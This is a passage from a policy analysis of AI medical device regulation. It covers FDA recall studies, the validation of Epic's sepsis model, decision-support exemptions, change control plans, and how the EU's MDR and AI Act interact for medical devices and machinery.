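Lee and colleagues also sorted the devices by whether the FDA's summaries reported no clinical validation, a test on existing data, or a prospective trial. After adjustment for clearance year, medical specialty and type of manufacturer, devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Because recalls are rare, this is close to 2.8 times the risk. Recalled devices without reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with about two for the other recalled devices. Tinglong Dai, a co-author, told MedTech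 Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials.

The association is plausible, but the measure behind it is weak. Because the summaries omit so much, some devices that Lee and colleagues classed as unvalidated may have had validation that the FDA never published. The devices classed as unvalidated may also differ from the others in ways the study did not adjust for, such as the number of hospitals using them. A spokesperson for the US health department, which oversees the FDA, told Healthcare Brew that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers, but did not identify an error.

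A recall can be a sign that clearance was weak or that surveillance is working. Publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another explanation is that these companies have more users and larger complaints departments, and so receive more reports of faults.

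The timing is more consistent with weak clearance. A diagnostic error that emerges within months was probably present when the FDA cleared the device, unless an update introduced it. Surveillance found the fault, but only after the device had reached patients. The follow-up was not quick either. When the study ended, 108 of the recalls were still open, including 20 that had been open for more than three years, though a recall can stay open in the database after most users have received the fix.

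The absence of a recall is even weaker evidence. People notice at once when a pump stops working, but a program that overlooks a tumour produces a normal-looking report, and someone must later compare it with the patient's diagnosis to discover the mistake. The study also excluded software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, so it missed faults fixed through those updates.

Lee and colleagues propose prospective testing before clearance, or clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. Expiring clearances would let devices reach patients while the evidence accumulates. Either approach would burden small firms. Of the 740 companies in the study that AuntMinnie summarises, 502 had only one authorised device, and many of them would struggle to pay for a trial. Limiting the requirement to devices whose errors are dangerous and hard to notice would cost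 less and still cover the cases where recalls are least likely to help.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of hospitals also adopted a prediction model that the FDA had not reviewed. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released the model in 2018. It estimates from a patient's record how likely the patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment matters. Epic had 42 per cent of the American acute-care market in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*.

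In June 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model, covering nearly 40,000 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019. They measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model reached 0.63, whereas Epic's fact sheet listed 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. At standard alert settings, the model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases among admitted patients, and 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to the review of earlier research in *External validation of the Epic sepsis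 predictive model*.

Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had used billing codes, which one of the Michigan researchers called imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The researcher accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model could be credited with predicting something the doctor already suspected. The Michigan team excluded scores produced after clinicians had intervened.

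FDA clearance would not necessarily have exposed the problem. A reviewer might have objected to the billing codes or the antibiotics, but a 510(k) could also have rested on the same kind of historical data. The missing check was a test on patients from a hospital that had played no part in developing the model. Any large hospital could have run one before switching on the alerts. No regulator caught the failure, and a university hospital found it by running such a test three years after the release.

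Epic released a substantially changed version of the model in 2022. Version 2 uses many decision trees instead of a single formula with fixed weights. It predicts sepsis using a clinical definition, and each hospital system can train it on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so its figures were broadly right this time.

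Even so, most of the model's alerts are false. In Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 visits analysed involved sepsis. Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold to catch 60 per cent of cases, so the model flagged about 25 of the 41 and missed 16. It also flagged 17 per cent of the other 959 visits, or about 163. Only 13 per cent of flagged visits involved sepsis, compared with 20 to 26 per cent at the other three sites. False alarms may be acceptable if the model catches a deadly illness early, but staff who see many of them may start to ignore correct alerts.

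On a scale of 0 to 100, the score needed to catch 60 per cent of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's alert setting could miss many more patients or overwhelm its nurses with alarms. Because each health system trains its own version, one product name now covers many different models, and no single test before sale could show how well all of them perform.

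How early the model warns is less certain. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, without showing clinicians the scores. The AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis. It was 0.89 for the definition used to train the model, but fell to 0.75 when the researchers kept only scores from before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, which doctors commonly do when they suspect sepsis. Wong and colleagues made a similar check and found a much smaller drop. Both studies tested prediction, but a model can predict well without saving lives if doctors would have acted just as soon without it.

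Researchers at the hospital group Northwell Health pooled outside studies of Epic's tools up to August 2025 and reported an average AUROC of 0.65 for sepsis. Epic replied, according to TechTarget, that most of those studies had examined first-generation models. That is a fair objection to using the average to judge version 2. But by Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using version 2.

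### Decision-support software that needs no clearance

Some medical software lawfully reaches hospitals without FDA review. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed certain clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart trace.
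- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, lists software that analyses patient information to detect sepsis and alert staff as an example of a device. The FDA reasons that professionals in an emergency have too little time to examine a recommendation, which makes them more prone to automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion. The guidance is not binding and does not assess particular products. If a developer sells such an alarm without clearance and the FDA takes no action, the clearance requirement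 does not protect patients in practice.

The FDA has loosened its policy for less urgent software. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave a risk score for a specific disease, or a single answer instead of a list of options, was a device. Since January 2026 the FDA has exercised "enforcement discretion" over software that offers one recommendation, meaning that it does not intend to enforce the device rules that apply to that software, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

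In one of the FDA's examples, a program that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test does not need review, but the same program does if it predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency does not make clear where the line falls between these two cases. They consider its past treatment of low-risk software too cautious, but warn that risk scores may endanger patients if developers have not properly validated them. The FDA made these changes without asking for public comment and can reverse them. An FDA official explained in a March 2026 webinar that the four conditions in the statute remain the same.

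A hospital could easily misread this policy. A vendor's truthful statement that its product needs no FDA clearance reflects how the agency sets its priorities and is not evidence of how well the product works.

For exempt software, the FDA relies heavily on disclosure to the doctor. It recommends that developers describe their data in enough detail for doctors to judge whether the test patients resemble their own, including by sex and ethnicity, and that they report any groups in which performance is poor or untested. In one of the FDA's examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram remains a device partly because doctors cannot see how the 100,000 training cases were distributed by hospital, breast density and ethnicity. The public summary of a cleared device may also lack this kind of detail. However, nobody reviews the disclosure for exempt software before sale, so the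 developer decides whether it is good enough.

AI models that hospitals build for their own patients fit poorly as either commercial devices or unregulated tools. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, opposes both options for models that academic medical centres develop and use, and wants Congress to create a separate framework for them, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

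### Updates that the FDA authorises in advance

Clearance applies to the device as the FDA reviewed it. A manufacturer that makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new clearance, which is awkward for AI because developers often improve a model by retraining it. Since the end of 2022, US law has therefore allowed a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan along with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, it may later make the planned changes without returning for permission. (EU law has its own rules for model updates.)

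A plan has three parts. The first lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release each new version, and what results a version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol in the second part controls those risks.

A hypothetical program detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and its plan allows the company to retrain it on images from two more brands of scanner. Under the plan's protocol, the company may release a new version only if it finds at least 92 per cent of cases in a set of 1,000 X-rays kept out of training and raises false alarms on no more than 8 per cent of healthy patients. If the company wants the program to detect pneumonia as well, it needs a new review, because the plan does not cover that use.

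The protection that an authorised plan offers depends on its test. A fixed minimum such as 92 per cent prevents the gradual decline that a chain of predicates can allow. If each version only had to come within a percentage point of the previous one, performance could still decline gradually within a single product. Congress prevented a related decline by requiring a competitor that uses the device as a predicate to compare its own product with the version the FDA reviewed, without the later changes. The test images can also go out of date, or developers can learn what they contain by testing against them repeatedly, so the protection also depends on the company's willingness to refresh its test data.

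Such plans are harder to write for generative AI, which can produce outputs that nobody listed in advance. According to Mesko, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI by September 2026. In August the agency asked in a discussion paper how it should evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). A plan for models that each hospital trains on its own records could require a test at every site before the local version is used. Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals using Epic's model run such a test themselves.

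## AI medical devices in the European Union: one product under two regulations

In the United States, a company that sells software for reading chest scans deals with one regulator, the FDA. To sell the software in the European Union, the company needs a certificate from a notified body under the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR). From 2 August 2028, the notified body must also assess the software against the AI Act. Legislators spent much of 2026 arguing over whether the AI Act protects patients in ways that the MDR does not.

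The MDR sorts devices by risk into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs a diagnosis, such as a program that marks suspected tumours on chest CT scans for a radiologist to review, normally falls into Class IIa or higher, so a notified body must take part in its conformity assessment. That requirement also makes the program high-risk under the AI Act's product route.

In June 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of representatives from all member states, and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board endorsed joint guidance, *MDCG 2025-6*, on how the two laws fit together. MDCG (2025) explains that the device's class decides whether the AI is high-risk, but high-risk AI does not raise the device's class. A program that a hospital builds for its own patients can avoid both checks, because the MDR lets hospitals make devices for their own use without a notified body,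 under certain conditions, and the guidance lists such devices as not high-risk.

### Comparing the requirements

In some places the two laws require the same proof twice, and in a few others they are in tension, although the guidance describes them as complementary almost throughout. The table compares how the two laws apply to the chest-scan program and similar devices.

| Requirement | MDR | AI Act | Relationship |
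|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Continuous control of risks to health and safety | The same, plus risks to fundamental rights | Mostly duplicated |
| Data quality | Reliable, representative clinical data | Representative training, validation and test data, examined for bias | Complementary |
| Human oversight | Safe design first, then alarms and other protection, then information | A design that lets people supervise the system and intervene | Complementary for reading scans, in tension for some autonomous devices |
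| Logging | Tracing of the device from maker to user | Automatic records of what the system does | Complementary |
| Clinical evidence | Evidence of safety, performance and, where applicable, benefit to patients | Tests of accuracy and robustness | Partly duplicated; the MDR requires more |
| Post-market monitoring | Surveillance and incident reports | Monitoring of the AI in use | Mostly duplicated, in tension over retraining |

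Both laws require the manufacturer to identify risks, reduce them and keep reviewing them for as long as the device is in use. If the program tends to miss small tumours close to the heart, the manufacturer must address this under both laws. The AI Act allows the manufacturer to do so through the risk-management process it already runs under the MDR.

The MDR concentrates on the clinical data that show how the finished device performs, while the AI Act also covers the data used to train it. Suppose most of the training scans with tumours came from a cancer hospital with one brand of scanner, and most of the healthy scans from a clinic with another. The program may learn to recognise the scanner instead of the tumour. If it does, it will score well on test scans from the same two places and then fail elsewhere. A reviewer who asks where the training scans came from has a good chance of noticing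 the problem.

The AI Act requires manufacturers to design systems for human oversight, so that people can supervise them and intervene. This suits a program that marks scans for a radiologist to accept or reject, but intervening can be dangerous in surgery. The guidance says software for a highly autonomous surgical device should not let a person interrupt critical parts of an operation if that would put the patient at risk. The AI Act ties oversight to the system's risk and autonomy, so a manufacturer can probably satisfy both laws, but it will have to justify leaving out the override.

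The AI Act requires the program to record events automatically while it runs. The MDR has no real counterpart to this logging requirement, although it makes it possible to trace which version of a product went to which hospital. If a patient is found to have a tumour a year after a clear scan, the logs can help investigators establish what the program did.

The MDR, the older law, demands more clinical evidence than the AI Act. The AI Act requires tests against metrics and thresholds that the manufacturer has set in advance, and one test on stored scans may count towards both laws' requirements. But the MDR's clinical evaluation must also address clinical benefit, which such a test cannot show. The AI Act has no equivalent requirement, so patients would lose little clinical evidence if legislators took medical devices out of it.

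Both laws require the manufacturer to collect information about how the device performs after it is sold. Article 73 of the AI Act avoids some double reporting. Makers of medical devices report injuries under the MDR, and they report an incident under the AI Act only if it involves a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

The two regulations' rules on retraining are harder to reconcile. Under the AI Act, a system that continues to learn after sale does not need a new assessment for changes that the manufacturer planned in advance and the original assessment covered. The MDR contains no such exemption, so a notified body may still have to approve the same change. According to the guidance, future EU advice is expected to build on international work on change control plans, similar to those the FDA already authorises.

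### How the Commission is to judge "equivalent" protection

The European Union's 2026 amendment lets the Commission remove duplicated requirements. Under the new Article 2(13) of the AI Act, the Commission must adopt delegated acts (binding rules it makes under a power granted by legislators) by 2 August 2027. The acts must name the AI systems concerned, the duties that no longer apply in full, and the conditions.

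The Commission may limit a duty only if the product law provides an "equivalent or higher level of protection of health, safety or fundamental rights" and the limitation leaves the AI Act's overall level of protection intact. Legislators were inconsistent about how much duplication they expected the Commission to find. According to recital 37 of the amendment, the AI Act complements the product laws without duplicating them, but in recital 5 the new power is described as a way to minimise duplication.

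Equivalence is fairly easy to judge when both laws protect the same thing. If each requires written procedures for handling complaints, for example, an official can compare the two texts. Equivalence is much harder to judge when one law protects health and the other also protects equal treatment.

In an invented example, a program checks 1,000 patients with lung tumours, 900 from a majority ethnic group and 100 from a minority. Version A of the program finds 92 per cent of tumours in the majority and 72 per cent in the minority (828 + 72 = 900 tumours). Version B finds 90 per cent and 88 per cent (810 + 88 = 898). Someone who counts only tumours found will prefer A, but someone concerned with discrimination will prefer B, because A misses 28 per cent of tumours in the minority and 8 per cent in the majority. There is no common scale for deciding how many missed tumours a given reduction in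 inequality is worth.

In practice the two aims overlap. A tumour missed because of biased data is both a health problem and a discrimination problem, and the guidance interprets the MDR's rules on clinical data as a reason to look for groups in which a model underperforms. But the MDR has no explicit duty to examine training data for prohibited discrimination. The guidance also states that the MDR does not explicitly address risks specific to AI, so it is difficult to argue that the MDR as a whole is equivalent.

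The "or" in the first condition could become a loophole. Under a literal reading, a product law could qualify by protecting health equally well, even if it did nothing for fundamental rights. Under the better reading, the Commission would compare the product law with everything the AI Act duty in question protects. The Commission may limit a duty only "to the extent that" protection is equivalent, so it could also limit only part of a duty. For example, it could accept the MDR's risk management for physical harm and keep the AI Act's version for discrimination. This would be the safest approach, but it would save manufacturers little work, since they would still have to go through both laws.

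Article 2(13) covers most of the technical requirements and the duties of providers, importers and distributors, but not Article 26, which sets out the duties of deployers such as hospitals. The Commission therefore cannot use Article 2(13) to release a hospital from monitoring the system or assigning trained staff to oversee it.

The schedule is tight. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend this by another three. If the Commission adopts its act on the last permitted day, manufacturers might not know until February 2028 which duties will apply to them that August. The MDR may also change in the meantime. A finding that the current MDR is equivalent would need to be reviewed if legislators later removed some of the checks that supported the finding.

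### Notified bodies that assess AI before designation

Under the amended Article 43(3), notified bodies for medical devices may assess AI before they are designated under the AI Act. The required check on their independence and competence covers four of the Act's conditions, including that they have staff who understand the relevant kinds of AI and data.

The purpose is practical, because devices could not reach the market without a notified body ready to assess them. Device assessors also have relevant experience, because AI software has needed certificates under the MDR for years. But evidence from an older designation may show only that a body could assess medical software, not that it could judge whether a training set meets the AI Act's requirements. Full designation would be more specific, because its codes distinguish, for example, between image-processing systems and generative AI.

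Recital 18 of the amendment describes this interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. It would therefore end at about the deadline for applying for designation, 28 January 2028, and six months before the AI requirements for devices start. The power helps manufacturers that want an early assessment, but a body that applies in January may still be waiting for designation in August. Article 43(3) itself sets no end date for the power. If courts or authorities follow the recital, some manufacturers could find that their usual notified body is allowed to certify the device but not the AI in it, even though everyone met the deadlines.

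The amendment also lets a body apply once, through a single procedure, for designation under both laws, but only where the product law offers such a procedure. The authority that designates a body for devices will normally handle the AI designation as well. This reduces paperwork, but an authority that overestimated a body's competence the first time may do so again.

### The dispute over moving devices to Section B

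Manufacturers want the simpler solution of moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I, so that only device law would apply to them directly. The Commission has proposed something close to this, but not consistently. Its Digital Omnibus proposal kept the AI Act directly applicable to devices and postponed the requirements. On 16 December 2025 it separately proposed revising the device regulations, which would also change Annex I of the AI Act, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

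The December proposal would largely stop the AI Act from applying to medical devices, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act and MDR regulate AI-enabled devices*. Assessment of the AI would become part of the device review. Osborne Clarke (2026) writes that notified bodies would need specific competence in AI, and that the law would keep requirements on data governance, robustness and human oversight.

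On 26 March 2026 Parliament voted to go further, with an amendment to the Digital Omnibus (Amendment 44) that would have moved the Section A products as a group to Section B (IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*, a summary from a Portuguese research institute). The Council, which represents member states' governments, wanted both laws to keep applying to medical devices, and its view prevailed in the deal of 7 May. Machinery did move to Section B, after what MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) describes as sustained pressure from Germany.

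MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, then turned to the revision of the device regulations, where the December proposal was still open. Parliament's public health committee voted on the proposal on 3 December 2026. The committee's text largely retains the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On the day of the vote, TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, criticised exemptions from the AI Act in the reform. The RAPS report and this criticism suggest that the committee kept the transfer in some form, though not necessarily in the Commission's wording.

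The vote does not change the law. The full Parliament has yet to decide, and the date is uncertain. In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) announced a December vote in Parliament, but this may have referred to the committee vote. Parliament must then agree with the Council, where national governments rejected the same idea in May.

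MedTech Europe argues that the MDR is already rigorous and that a second set of duties adds work and delay without adding safety. Its paper *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. The maker must already demonstrate clinical validity, monitor the product after sale and manage safety over its whole life. Another example is a continuous glucose monitor, where the risk from the AI is inseparable from the risk of the device. This is a good argument for having one assessor look at the whole product.

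It is a weaker argument for leaving the AI Act, because Article 43(3) already provides for a single procedure under device law that includes the AI requirements. The remaining burden is the extra content, and it can still be serious for small firms. About 90 per cent of Europe's more than 38,000 medical technology companies are small or medium-sized, according to a document from the Council of the European Union. The 2026 amendment gives small and medium-sized companies a shorter documentation form, which notified bodies must accept.

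Delay can also harm patients. As a rough example, suppose a good chest-scan program would help doctors find 40 more treatable tumours a year, and the AI assessment delays it by three months. Doctors would then miss 10 of those tumours. Suppose also that one program in 20 has a serious flaw that device review misses, and that the AI assessment catches half of these flaws. The assessment would prevent as many missed tumours as it causes only if an undetected flaw led to about 400 missed tumours, since 400 × 1/20 × 1/2 = 10. If manufacturers start early enough to avoid the delay, any flaw the assessment catches is a net benefit to patients. In its statement on the May deal, MedTech Europe warns of slower access but doesn't estimate the delay.

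Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), a paper by three legal and technology researchers published two days before Parliament's March vote, argues against placing medical AI in Section B. There, medical AI would keep its high-risk label but lose most of the duties that go with it until the Commission wrote new ones into device law. The timing and content of those new duties would be uncertain. A patient or hospital that took the label as evidence of strict checks would have false assurance.

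The paper also calls for safeguards "now", but the 2026 amendment has weakened this argument. Even if devices stay in Section A, the safeguards will not take effect before August 2028. Legislators could also attach a deadline to the transfer, as they did for machinery.

Health Action International is right that a transfer to Section B would leave a gap in hospitals' duties unless legislators added similar duties to device law. The AI Act requires a hospital to use the system according to its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and inform the provider of problems. These rules for deployers do not apply to Section B products, and the MDR gives users of devices no regulatory responsibilities, as Hogan Lovells notes. Many risks arise in the hospital, for example when a tired radiologist accepts the system's all-clear without looking closely at the scan.

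TÜV-Verband warns that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks and MedTech Europe's members pay for them, so neither is a neutral judge of how many are needed. But the reform would loosen device law in other ways. As Trevino describes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, it would end fixed five-year recertification and relax the classification of certain devices. If some AI software moved down to Class I and no longer needed a notified body, it would also stop being high-risk through the product route, even if devices stayed in Section A.

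The reform also has supporters outside the industry. The European Economic and Social Committee (2026), which advises EU legislators on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, welcomed the simplification of device law by 191 votes to none, with four abstentions. The vote covered the whole reform, and device rules can be simplified while keeping the AI Act's requirements.

### Whether two checks catch more errors than one

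One argument for keeping both laws is that the second check can catch unsafe programs that the first missed. As with assessors and buyers, this helps less if both checks miss the same ones. Suppose each check misses 20 per cent of unsafe programs. If their errors are independent, both miss the same program in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of cases. If each misses a share *m* and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the share that both miss is *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*). With a correlation of 0.5, this is 12 per cent, so the second check catches half as many of the missed programs as it would if the errors were independent. With a correlation of 1, it is 20 per cent, so the second check catches none of them.

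The correlation is probably high under the present arrangement. The same notified body will usually apply both laws, and the same manufacturer will pay it. The body will also work from the same evidence, because the AI Act requires a single set of technical documentation covering both laws, as the Finnish regulator Fimea explains. If the test scans in that documentation come from unrepresentative hospitals, the body may accept the same misleading accuracy figure in both parts of the assessment, much as PIP's auditors accepted its false batch records.

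For Class IIa and many Class IIb devices, a notified body can issue a certificate without reading every product's technical file. It must assess at least one representative device for each category or group, and MDCG confirms that these sampling rules also apply to the AI requirements. A company with several imaging programs could therefore receive a certificate covering a chest-scan program whose file nobody outside the company has read.

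If 100 programs are unsafe and a notified body reads one file in four, it reviews 25 of them. If its check misses 20 per cent of the unsafe programs it reviews, it catches 20, and the other 80 pass. A second, fully independent check of the same files, with the same miss rate, would catch four more, leaving 76. Reading more files would catch far more unsafe programs than applying a second law to the same ones. This example leaves out the audit of the company's quality system, which covers all its products, and the further files that the body samples in later years.

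The case for the AI Act is stronger where it requires evidence that device reviewers would not otherwise see. Records of where the training data came from can reveal a flaw that does not appear in the test results, and logs can show problems that arise only in use. A second risk-management document adds much less, and duties of that kind are the natural candidates to limit under Article 2(13).

The hospital is the most independent of these checks, because it has its own patients and scanners and did not write the manufacturer's file. But while Article 26 of the AI Act requires a hospital to monitor a high-risk system in use, it does not require the hospital to test the system on its own patients before switching it on. A test of this kind exposed the weaknesses of Epic's first sepsis model.

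## Machinery and cybersecurity: when one law's assessment counts under another

The European Union's 2026 amendment to the AI Act moved the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, from Section A of Annex I to Section B, a transfer that makers of medical devices are still campaigning for. Most of the AI Act will therefore never apply directly to high-risk AI in robots or forklifts, and the Commission must write AI requirements into machinery law instead.

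The amendment also copied a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected products, into the AI Act. Under this rule, a product that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Both changes are meant to spare manufacturers a second assessment.

### The duties that move to machinery law

Under the amended Article 8 of the Machinery Regulation, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that add AI requirements to Annex III, the Regulation's list of health and safety requirements. These delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and four further articles, but Article 8 leaves out several other duties.

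| AI Act provision | Duty | Named for transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter III, Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15) | Risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Yes |
| Article 17 | Quality management system | Yes |
| Article 19 | Keeping the system's logs | Yes |
| Article 72 | Monitoring after sale | Yes |
| Article 73 | Reporting serious incidents | Yes |
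| Article 25 | Cooperation between the provider and its suppliers | No |
| Article 26 | Deployers' duties | No |
| Article 49 | Registration in the EU database | No |

The missing registration duty makes no difference, because the AI Act requires registration only for Annex III uses. The missing deployers' duties matter more, because Article 26 would have required a factory with a high-risk robot to oversee and monitor it, as a hospital must with a high-risk device, and to inform the workers affected. The Machinery Regulation applies to the companies that make and sell machines. EU workplace safety law obliges employers to provide safe equipment, but legislators did not write it with AI in mind. The Commission cannot use its new power to fill this gap, because that power only lets it add product requirements.

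Article 25 requires a supplier of an AI model or component to agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. Because the article is omitted, a robot maker that buys a vision model from a much larger company may now have to bargain for details of the training data.

The Commission also has some discretion over the duties on the list, because it must carry over only the "relevant" requirements. EU machinery law applies in Northern Ireland, so the British government has published its own reading. Its *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) suggests that the Commission may adapt the requirements to the sector and leave out those whose risks machinery law already addresses. That would avoid duplication, but the Commission would have to make the same difficult judgement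 about equivalent protection as it does when using its power over Section A products.

### Whether a safety law can protect fundamental rights

The new provisions must be "health and safety requirements", which suggests that the Commission cannot add duties on privacy or discrimination for their own sake. But the provisions must also reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management and data, which cover fundamental rights, and give a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act. The Commission can therefore probably carry over a duty on fundamental rights where it also affects physical safety. Going further would be legally risky, because a delegated act may change only the non-essential elements of a law, and giving a safety law a new purpose is arguably an essential change.

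For many machines, this limit would make little difference. If a robot's person detector is less reliable for wheelchair users, the fault is both discriminatory and dangerous, and a safety requirement can oblige the manufacturer to test for it. If the robot's cameras also record how often each worker pauses, nobody is in physical danger, so a safety requirement would be poorly suited to the problem. Data protection law still applies to those recordings. Software that evaluates workers can also be high-risk under Annex III, and IBF Solutions, which sells software for CE marking, points out that this is still true after the transfer.

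The transfer may create a smaller problem for bias testing. To check how well the detector recognises wheelchair users, the manufacturer may need health data about the people in its test images. The AI Act's exception for such testing, Article 4a, is not among the provisions that apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. On a literal reading, the manufacturer could be required to look for bias without having the exception that makes some of the testing lawful. It could still use images of volunteers who have given explicit consent.

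### Which AI systems are safety components

The new requirements will apply only to machinery AI that is high-risk through the AI Act's product route, Article 6(1). They will therefore cover an AI system built into a machine only if the system is a safety component and the machine requires third-party assessment.

Under the original definition, a component counted as a safety component if it fulfilled a safety function, a term the definition did not explain, or if its failure endangered people or property. Under the amended version, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The provider determines that purpose. New Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b) overrides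 this exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so a provider cannot avoid the rules by describing a dangerous component as a convenience.

The definition now appears to exclude optimisation systems whose failure would wreck equipment without endangering anyone, because Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety.

Imagine a factory robot that works beside people and contains three AI systems:

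- The collision-avoidance system stops the arm when a worker comes too close. Its purpose is to prevent injuries, so it is a safety component.
- The speed optimiser chooses how fast the arm moves. Whether it qualifies depends on what else limits the speed.
- The quality camera looks for flaws in finished parts. If it checks only the paint, Article 6(1a) excludes it.

For the optimiser, suppose the collision-avoidance system detects a stationary worker when the arm is 0.5 metres away. It takes 0.2 seconds to react, then slows the arm by 5 metres per second every second. At speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*. At 1 metre per second the arm stops within 0.3 metres. At 2 metres per second it needs 0.8 metres and hits the worker, even though the collision-avoidance system has worked as designed.

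If a fault in the optimiser can raise the robot's speed from 1 to 2 metres per second, the optimiser's failure endangers people, and Article 6(1b) makes it a safety component. If a separate controller caps the speed at 1 metre per second regardless of the optimiser's output, the same fault is harmless and Article 6(1a) excludes the optimiser. The provider therefore needs to examine the whole robot before classifying any part of it.

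The camera is harder to classify if it inspects car brakes. A crack it misses could injure a driver months later. Article 6(1b) is worded broadly enough to cover such an injury, although legislators may have been thinking mainly of people near the machine. Article 6(1a) exempts only the "non-safety related aspects" of quality control, which is a further reason to treat the brake camera as a safety component.

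The other condition, third-party assessment, may exclude more systems than the new definition does. Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the machines concerned. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, Part A contains six categories for which third-party assessment is compulsory. Two of them cover safety functions based on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", whether sold separately or built into a machine. If the system is built in, the notified body assesses only that system. Makers of Part B machines may assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. The British department considers that these machines meet the condition even when their makers assess them.

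Many person detectors learn from examples during development and do not change after sale. If "self-evolving" means that a system keeps learning in use, these detectors fall outside the machine-learning categories. Unless the robot is on the list for another reason, its collision-avoidance system would then not be high-risk, even though it is a safety component.

Four associations of machinery manufacturers complained that the meaning of these categories was unsettled and asked for a delay of at least 24 months, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. They dropped that request in early 2026. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) had opposed the delay, arguing that Annex I was clear and that assessment by a notified body was crucial. The Commission is helping to prepare a guide to the Regulation, but the guide will not be binding.

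Trade unions have focused on the definition of a safety component. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, ETUC representatives describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague and never triggers the emergency brake. They fear that narrowing the definition further could exclude this system. It clearly qualifies under the present wording because it is meant to prevent collisions. The greater risk to workers is that the forklift does not require third-party assessment.

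The British department expects that relatively few machines now meet both conditions. If so, the transfer will have little effect on manufacturers or workers at first, but more as AI spreads.

### Whether there is a gap before August 2028

The AI Act's requirements for products do not apply before 2 August 2028, so a robot sold in 2027 would not have had to meet them even if machinery had stayed in Section A. IndustriAll Europe, a federation of industrial trade unions, says the transfer creates "a major regulatory gap", and the Social Europe article describes a "two-year limbo" while the Commission prepares the new rules. But workers lost a year of protection when legislators postponed the product rules from August 2027, and they would have lost it even without the transfer.

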